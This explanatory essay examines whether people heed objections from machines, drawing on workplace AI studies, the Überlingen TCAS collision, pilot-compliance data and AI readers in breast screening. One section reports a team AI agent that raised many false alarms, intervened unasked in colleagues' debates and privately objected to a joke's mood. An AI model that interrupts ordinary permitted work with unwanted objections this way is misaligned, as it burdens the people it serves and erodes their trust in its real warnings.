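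Less shame may not make people heed criticism more, either. In a second study, Liao and colleagues surveyed 659 employees at nine Chinese companies. Employees who reported more criticism from leaders also reported more shame and more effort to improve their skills and take on new work. Those who reported more criticism from AI reported more anger and more effort to avoid demanding tasks. If criticism caused these reactions, a leader's criticism would be more painful than an AI's but would also make employees try harder to improve.

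The survey can't establish that, because employees themselves reported the criticism, their feelings and their behaviour. The correlation between anger and avoiding demands was 0.88, and between shame and self-improvement 0.86, which is suspiciously high for a feeling and the behaviour supposed to follow from it. People who rated one set of questions highly may have tended to rate the other highly too. Neither study measured whether anyone changed a decision, so the evidence about emotions doesn't favour either source.

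### False alarms

A machine that checks everything can raise many false alarms even if it is quite accurate. Suppose a team makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are seriously wrong. An AI agent objects to 90 of the bad decisions and to 5% of the 9,900 good ones. That makes 495 false alarms, so the agent is right in 90 of its 585 objections, or about 15%. If it objected to 1% of the good decisions instead, it would raise 99 false alarms and be right nearly half the time.

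A first officer who dislikes confrontation might object to 60 of the bad decisions and 20 of the good ones. The officer misses more mistakes than the agent does, but 75% of the officer's objections are right. A captain who has worked with both could reasonably take the officer's objection more seriously, even if the agent uses the same words. Because people are reluctant to speak up, they withhold some good warnings, but the warnings they do give are more informative. An agent has no such reluctance unless its designers set a threshold for speaking.

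Even with 495 false alarms for 90 correct warnings, it is still better to defer to the agent every time if a missed mistake does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a needless change of plan. That is probably true of a stall warning, but not of a complaint about the wording of a report. People weigh these harms differently. Parasuraman and Riley point out in *Humans and Automation* that trust, workload and risk all influence whether people use automation, and that large differences between individuals make their choices hard to predict.

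People can react strongly to a machine's mistakes once they know about them. When Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90% of participants on the last question, while one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. The figures for human advisers, 51% and 45%, did not differ reliably.

The AI's greater loss of influence looks like algorithm aversion, but the human advisers had less influence to lose. In the first conversation, they persuaded only about half of the people who disagreed with them, compared with 83% for the AI. Even the AI with the poor record persuaded people at least as often as the humans did. A machine may therefore lose more influence than a colleague after false alarms without being heeded less often. It loses no influence if people never learn which alarms were false.

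### An AI that sometimes stays silent

People can also tire of good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

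For one group, the AI gave advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would give advice only when it judged its input useful, and on two of the middle four decisions it displayed "No advice available." The researchers had actually chosen those two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended to each person a good option other than the one they had picked. This is closer to an objection than the advice in most experiments, although people expected the advice and nobody was watching them.

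| Participants' rating of their own financial skill | Switched when the AI always advised | Switched when the AI sometimes stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The silences made people who thought themselves skilled more willing to take the AI's advice. The slight drop among everyone else was not statistically reliable. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how often their first answers were good.

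Among the confident participants, the AI's silence seems to have maintained interest in its advice more than it increased it. Before the first silence, both groups accepted the advice at similar rates when their own first choice was poor (57% and 61%). Afterwards, acceptance fell to 41% in the group that always received advice, but was 67% in the group that sometimes received none. All the advice was sound, so false alarms can't explain the fall.

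Wolczynski and colleagues believe the reason is the mental effort confident participants spend repeatedly weighing the AI's opinion against their own. These participants reported less of this effort when the AI sometimes stayed silent (2.14 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

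The AI's advice may have irritated people. On the two decisions where the AI said nothing to one group, it told the other group to switch to a different good option, even if they had already chosen a good one. So the experiment compared silence with advice that was sometimes pointless. The researchers found no sign that confident people who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later. However, only 115 participants were in the confident group, and about half of them received constant advice, so this check could have missed a moderate effect.

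Pilots and surgeons presumably resemble the confident participants more than the others. They may be more likely to heed an agent's objections if it stays silent when it has little to add. The experiment had no human adviser, so we don't know whether people tire of a talkative colleague just as quickly. They probably do to some extent, but few colleagues would comment on every decision.

### Polite and rude automation

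*Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2004) made an influential case that manners matter even for machines that don't pretend to be people. In the experiment, as summarised by Guyton (2021) in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, sixteen people, some of them pilots, used a flight simulator with an automated aid that was either polite or rude, and right either 80% or 60% of the time. People trusted the polite aid more and performed better with it. They did nearly as well with the polite aid at 60% reliability as with the rude one at 80%.

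If that result held generally, good manners could make up for a large loss of accuracy, which would be alarming in a system meant to catch errors, but later experiments found something different. In *Could you be a little nicer?*, de Visser, Shaw and colleagues (2009) had 14 people send unmanned vehicles to rescue sites in a firefighting simulation while an assistant gave recommendations in a friendly or rude voice. In preliminary results, accuracy was higher with the rude voice. People were also less aware of the situation around them when the assistant was friendly but only 60% reliable.

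Guyton tested 204 students on two versions of a task, dispatching taxis and choosing battlefield targets. The students trusted the polite automation more on some questions but performed better with the rude automation in some conditions. A summary of the published study from catlab, a Clemson University laboratory, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), attributes the better performance to greater reliance on the rude automation. That reliance helped when the automation recommended decisions and was right 80% of the time. Rude automation also increased people's workload and reduced their self-confidence.

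The findings may conflict partly because the studies tested different kinds of rudeness. According to de Visser and colleagues, the rude aid in the 2004 experiment kept interrupting people, which takes up attention whatever the tone. Their own assistant instead used a rude tone of voice. Badly timed objections may therefore do harm, while a sharp tone might get people to act. But the early experiments were small, and the student study found benefits only in some conditions, so none of these studies justifies designing a rude assistant.

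These experiments were done before people routinely took advice from conversational language models, or used simpler automation, and they didn't compare a rude machine with an equally rude person. Jones and colleagues found that, of the tactics they identified in transcripts of actual arguments, flattery had the strongest association with success. But advisers chose their own tactics, so they may have complimented people who were already starting to agree.

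An agreeable tone may not always help. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) proposes that a language model that doesn't adapt to a user's opinion can seem to be giving orders, which may provoke resistance, but that one that does adapt may seem insincere. An agent that objects would have to be courteous without giving up its objection.

### Calling the AI an employee

A title can change how people treat an AI even when its work stays the same. *Talking body* cites early research by Nass and others in which people viewed a computer more positively when researchers labelled it a teammate. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied a modern version of this label in companies in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers they surveyed, 23% said their organization listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts.

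In the experiment that followed, 813 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. They read that the documents came from an AI tool they used, from an AI employee named ALEX-3 or from a human employee named Alex. The documents were the same in all three cases. The main measure of error catching, F1, combines the share of errors managers found with the share of their flags that pointed to real errors.

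Across all the managers, the label made no detectable difference. But among those whose organizations already had AI agents on their org charts, the "AI employee" label lowered the F1 score for catching errors by about 0.07, or 16%, from an average of 0.44 with the "AI tool" label. These managers also asked for an additional review 22 percentage points more often, from a base of 50%. They assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI. The "human employee" label did not produce a similar drop in error catching.

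Wiles and colleagues argue that managers check a tool's output as if it were their own work but treat an employee's output as somebody else's responsibility. An AI can't be disciplined, however, so when managers shift responsibility to it, nobody is really held accountable. One manager the researchers interviewed said of an AI's mistake that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

The finding is less certain than the 16% figure suggests. If the share of managers with AI agents on their charts was about the same in the experiment as in the survey, the drop comes from fewer than 200 managers split across three labels. The descriptions also differed in more than the title. Managers read that they had only recently started using the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, so they might have checked the tool's work more carefully because it was new. But the human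 employee had also been there for six months, and managers did not become less careful with his drafts.

This experiment had people review an AI's work and didn't test how they respond when an AI objects to theirs. The results could carry over in two opposing ways. A manager who checks ALEX-3's drafts less carefully might also accept its objections without examining them, which would give it more influence but lead the manager to act on more false alarms. Or the manager might send the objection to somebody else for review, as many did with the drafts, and nobody would heed it until that review was done.

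## What happens at work when a machine objects?

Some machines already object to people's decisions at work. A collision-avoidance system may order a descending crew to climb, screening software may mark a mammogram that two radiologists passed as normal, and an AI agent may comment in a shared document that a colleague's text is wrong. Unlike most participants in advice experiments, these workers didn't ask for a second opinion, and they may lose something by ignoring one. But none of the studies of these settings varied only whether the objection was labelled as coming from a machine or a person, so they can't isolate the label's effect.

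| Setting | What the machine does | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Comments and sends messages on almost any subject | Anyone on the team, simply by ignoring it |
| Cockpit | Orders a climb, a descent or a change in vertical speed | The pilots, but only if obeying would be more dangerous |
| Breast screening | Marks a suspicious scan | A panel of radiologists, after discussing the scan |

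### An AI agent on the team

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* describes Team Agent, an agent that a large technology company placed in more than 20 of its teams over five months. The paper doesn't name the company, but all the authors work at Google. Team Agent had its own account, much like an employee's, and could read a team's chats and documents, file bug reports and message people. It often acted without anyone asking. In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, mostly software engineers.

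Some of Team Agent's most disruptive objections were about documents. It treated every file as equally current, so when a later version differed from an early draft, it reported the revision as a contradiction. One participant described developers arriving in the morning to find a series of comments saying that something was wrong, needed updating or didn't match another document. The developers heeded the objections in the broad sense, since they stopped work to re-examine the documents, which took up part of the morning.

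False alarms like these give people a reason to stop paying attention to the alarms. One participant began ignoring Team Agent early on, after learning "not to trust it", and another felt obliged to watch everything it did.

Other corrections were welcome. One participant was glad when Team Agent messaged them that their work had drifted from the team's plan. This is the clearest case in the interviews of someone appreciating a sound challenge. The same person liked its suggestion that a long chat exchange should become a meeting. Another participant praised it for asking two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread.

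It handled disagreements less well. It sometimes mistook a friendly debate between colleagues in the chat for a conflict and offered to arrange a meeting. One participant pointed out that the offer is awkward to ignore, because the colleagues then have to turn down a meeting with each other that neither wanted. So dismissing a machine can be socially awkward, at least when other people are watching.

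Participants were most divided over Team Agent's comments on how people behaved. When an engineering lead told it in a team-wide channel to stop talking, it replied privately that it would prefer to get such criticism in private. The lead was impressed and shared the message with the group. But another participant was "freaked" out when the agent missed the sarcasm in a joke and privately objected to the joke's mood. A third felt pressure to be positive all the time in case the agent complained.

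Some people also disliked taking direction from an agent at all. One participant had noticed this in colleagues, and another said people object to being "babysat". Others described Team Agent as a "talkative intern" or a "failing apprentice", which placed it below them. Yet one participant wanted it to be less deferential and to challenge people as a good program manager would.

A few participants compared the agent directly with human colleagues. The participant who would dislike career feedback from any agent welcomed it from senior people, and another thought giving such feedback was a manager's job and never an agent's. A third said people would take time to explain things to a junior colleague who needed help, but expected an agent to be useful straight away. If that is typical, people are less patient with an agent that is learning how a team works than with a new employee. But this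 is one person's impression, and it concerns agents that need help rather than agents that object.

An agent can also affect whether people respond to one another. One participant said that when someone asked for help in the chat and Team Agent reacted, colleagues assumed the problem was being handled and said nothing, even though the agent wasn't helping. Some people moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to chats the agent couldn't see, which left it little chance to challenge decisions made there.

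This qualitative study covers one company, whose employees were unusually accustomed to experimenting with AI. The researchers chose people with both positive and negative views, so the interviews show the range of reactions but not how common each one was. The interviews also rely on people's memories. The more than 41,000 messages between Team Agent and its users might show how often somebody changed a document or a plan after an objection, but the study didn't analyse them that way.

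Some of the authors had built the agent, which gave them an interest in how it came across. Other researchers at the same company recruited the participants and analysed the interviews, and the developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations. The paper describes the agent's failures openly, so there is little sign that this arrangement softened the account.

### Two orders over Überlingen

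On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, announces an instruction called a resolution advisory. When both crews receive one, the instructions are meant to have one aircraft climb and the other descend.

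*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision from flight recorders, radio traffic and radar. TCAS first alerted both crews to traffic. Seven seconds later the controller, who had noticed the conflict too late, told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. The instructor in command called for the descent before the controller had finished speaking. Just as the pilot at the controls pushed the nose down, 36 seconds before the collision, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

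The Tupolev's copilot, who sat behind the other pilots and had no official function on the flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. "Descend?" the copilot asked. The pilot at the controls pulled back for a moment and the descent stopped getting faster, but the controller repeated his order and the pilot pushed forward again. The navigator remarked that the other aircraft would pass beneath them, which was a reason not to descend. TCAS then issued a stronger instruction to climb, and the copilot repeated that it said "climb". Eight seconds later the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

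The Boeing's crew had followed TCAS's instruction to descend. The copilot was away from his seat when the first alert sounded, but he returned in time to urge the captain to descend harder. The other aircraft was descending too, so following the instruction did not prevent the collision.

The Tupolev's instructor followed a person's order over a machine's, but not obviously out of prejudice against machines. The controller had spoken first, so the crew was already descending when TCAS issued the opposite instruction. He also had authority over their altitude, and he repeated his order. Two human colleagues gave the instructor reasons to doubt the descent, and he didn't act on those either. He kept descending even after the copilot, who had no formal role, voiced the TCAS instruction.

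The crew also had no clear rule to follow. BFU listed the regulations on TCAS among the causes of the accident, calling them incomplete and partly contradictory. According to *Überlingen*, an account of the accident by the company MiGFlug, the TCAS pilot's guide described the system as a back-up to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. The pilots and the navigator had all received TCAS training, but none of the crew had done simulator exercises that rehearse a realistic flight from start to finish.

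MiGFlug reports that in November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gave resolution advisories precedence over controllers' instructions. German investigators had asked for the change, as had the Japanese investigators of the 2001 near miss in which a controller addressed the wrong aircraft.

### How often pilots follow the system now

Pilots now have very little discretion. OPSGROUP, a flight-operations organisation, says the ICAO rule requires pilots to follow the advisory unless something more dangerous, such as terrain or a stall, prevents it. The rule is so strict because, when both aircraft receive an advisory, each crew's safety depends on the other crew obeying, as the Überlingen collision showed.

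Even so, pilots often respond too weakly or not at all. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) draws on a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. Michalski and Drozdowski work for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic control across Europe. From more than nine million flight hours, they collected 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and could assess the response to most of them.

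The table shows what the aircraft were doing after eight seconds. It allows pilots five seconds to react and accounts for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed.

| Advisory | Number | Followed | Too weak | No clear response | Wrong direction | Too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 63% | 28% | 4% | under 1% | 5% |
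| All | 1,029 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

A stricter method from the same study gives much worse results, which OPSGROUP repeated: pilots followed 38% of advisories, and 34% of aircraft moved in the opposite direction. But this method makes no allowance for reaction time. An aircraft climbing at more than 2,000 feet a minute when it received a TCAS advisory to level off might still be climbing eight seconds later, and the method would count this as moving the wrong way even if the pilot was already slowing the climb. The more lenient method better reflects what pilots were trying to do.

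The high figure for levelling off may overstate how readily pilots obey TCAS. The system typically issues that advisory when an aircraft is approaching its assigned altitude fast and another aircraft is at the next level, so the pilot was usually going to level off anyway. Some of this compliance, like some of the acceptance in workplace studies, is agreement with a decision people had already made. An order to climb or descend is more likely to require a change of plan, and only about a third of crews followed one fully.

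Crews' responses differed with what the aircraft was doing at the time. TCAS told 38 crews in level flight to climb or descend. Two followed the advisory fully, 11 responded weakly and 24 barely changed their vertical speed. Another 53 crews were in the Tupolev's position, descending when the system told them to climb. Of those, 13 followed the advisory, 31 responded weakly, eight made no clear response and one descended faster. Most of these 53 crews therefore began to comply, though often too weakly, and very few did what the Tupolev's crew had done. The radar data doesn't show how many had a controller telling them the opposite.

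A weak response still counts as heeding, but it may not be enough. In the closest encounters, the two aircraft that followed an order to climb passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 625 feet, compared with 297 feet for the 17 that made no clear response. With so few aircraft, these figures are only suggestive.

Michalski and Drozdowski didn't investigate why pilots failed to comply. Lack of practice may be a better explanation than the popular one, that pilots can see the other aircraft and judge for themselves, because crews also failed to follow advisories at high altitude, where that is less likely. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, training covers the less common and more demanding advisories, such as those that make an aircraft cross the other's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

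It is also unclear whether compliance has improved. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights, in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action after a first warning and 36% after a follow-up. These rates look better than the later results, but the studies probably counted failures differently. None of these figures includes a human comparison, such as how often pilots correctly carry out a controller's urgent instructions. They show that pilots heed the machine less than the rule requires, but not that they heed it less than they would a person.

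The industry has tried to make advisories rarer and easier to follow. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends that pilots approach an assigned altitude more slowly, which should prevent some advisories to level off. Airbus offers one function that reduces advisories in congested airspace and another that uses the autopilot or flight director to help crews follow them. The second function leaves less room for a weak response because the crew no longer has to judge the manoeuvre unaided.

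### When the AI marks a scan

Breast screening allows a closer comparison between a machine's objection and a person's. In many programmes two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and if either finds something suspicious, a panel decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Researchers in Sweden and Germany added AI software as a third reader that could also send a scan to the panel on its own. When only the AI flags a scan, it contradicts two radiologists who thought the scan was normal.

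*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) analysed scans from 54,991 women in Sweden. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,356 women at six German sites. The German rows below come from subtracting the published totals from one another.

| Who flagged the scan | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
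|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: one radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14%) | 9 |
| Sweden: AI only | 1,886 | 86 (5%) | 19 |
| Germany: one or both radiologists, but not the AI | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 |
| Germany: AI only | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 |

In both countries the panels were much more likely to act on a radiologist's flag than on the AI's. Yet when they did act on the AI's, they found cancer more often. In Sweden, 22% of the women recalled after a flag from the AI alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a flag from one radiologist. In Germany the figures were roughly 7% and 3%.

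A single standard applied to both the AI and the radiologists could produce this pattern, even though the panels seem to have demanded stronger evidence from the AI. Suppose a panel recalls every woman whose chance of cancer seems to be above 2%. If the AI's flags are a mixture of obvious false alarms and a few very suspicious scans, the panel will recall few women and find cancer in a high proportion of them. If the radiologists' flags are mostly borderline cases just above 2%, the panel will recall many women and find cancer in a low proportion of them.

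Another pair of Swedish figures is harder to dismiss. When two radiologists flagged a scan and the AI didn't, the panel recalled 57% of the 629 women and found nine cancers. When the AI and one radiologist flagged it, the panel recalled only 39% of 632 women but found 61 cancers. The first group could have contained as much cancer as the second only if the panel missed about 52 cancers among the 269 women it didn't recall. That would be 19% of those women, compared with 2.5% of the women it did recall. So the AI's support for a radiologist was almost certainly a better sign of cancer than a second radiologist's support, yet the panel acted on it less often. The AI had too little influence here, whether judged against a human colleague's influence or against its own accuracy.

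That may not be a reaction to the label. The dermatologists in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment responded similarly to both labels. The screening panels also could not have known in advance how accurate the AI would be.

The make-up of the panel may have mattered too. In Germany, the panel was two readers and a programme director. If those were the two who had read the scan, a flag from the AI alone went mainly to people who had already judged the scan normal. A radiologist who had raised a concern would then have been there to defend it, whereas the software could only highlight a region and give it a score.

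Some of the AI's findings may also have been hard for a person to confirm. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI detected in Germany were of a type that tends to carry lower risk, and several appeared as subtle distortions of the tissue. The average radiologist was worse than the software at spotting such distortions (67% compared with 92%). A panel that looks again and sees nothing has reason to dismiss even a correct flag.

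Nobody knows how many correct objections the panels rejected, because Lehnen and colleagues counted a woman as free of cancer if the panel recommended no further tests. A cancer that the AI marked and the panel dismissed would therefore look like a false alarm. The AI certainly raised many false alarms. It increased the number of cancers found by 9.5%, from 105 to 115, but gave the panels 861 extra scans to discuss, about 86 for each additional cancer.

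### Rules, alerts and conversations

The screening programmes required panels to consider every objection the AI raised, but not to agree with it. In the broad sense, the panels heeded every flag, although they recalled only a small share of the women. The rule for pilots goes further and settles in advance whose instruction to follow, because a crew that could die within half a minute has no time for discussion. No rule required people to consider or follow Team Agent's comments. Each person decided whether a comment deserved a reply, and members of the same team could disagree.

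A rule isn't enough by itself, since many pilots with a clear obligation and some training still respond weakly. But it does settle whether the machine is entitled to object, which Team Agent's colleagues kept arguing about. A pilot who obeys TCAS is following a procedure, not accepting the system as a superior or admitting that its judgment is better, and that may make it easier to give way in front of a crew.

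Procedures suit TCAS and screening software partly because both produce alerts. An alert has a fixed form and a narrow subject, so people know what it means, but they can't ask for its reasons. A conversational agent can explain itself, which made an AI much more persuasive than a one-line message in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. None of the evidence from cockpits or screening panels covers objections from such an agent, so we can't assume that a radiologist who dismisses a highlighted region would also dismiss an agent that could describe what was wrong with it.

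Doctors also get alerts when they prescribe a risky combination of drugs. The override rate, the share of these alerts after which the doctor keeps the prescription, is a poor measure of whether doctors heed them. Overrides include cases where the doctor dismissed the alert unread, but also cases where the doctor re-examined the decision because of the alert and ordered a blood test, or already knew about the interaction and had planned for it.

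TCAS and Team Agent also differ in the range of subjects they cover. TCAS issues instructions only about other aircraft, so a crew can learn how to treat those instructions. Team Agent commented on code, documents, meetings and jokes, and the quality of its comments varied widely by subject. One participant found this made the agent hard to judge, because people who are excellent at one part of a job are seldom terrible at another. A false correction to a document could therefore lead people to ignore the agent when it found a real fault in the code.

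Several participants thought an agent should earn its freedom to intervene, as a new employee does, by starting with easy tasks. One suggested a code of conduct for agents, with additions for each team. A team could use such a code to set how seriously people must take each kind of objection. For instance, it might require somebody to answer when the agent reports that a software change conflicts with an agreed design, but switch off the agent's comments on people's tone.
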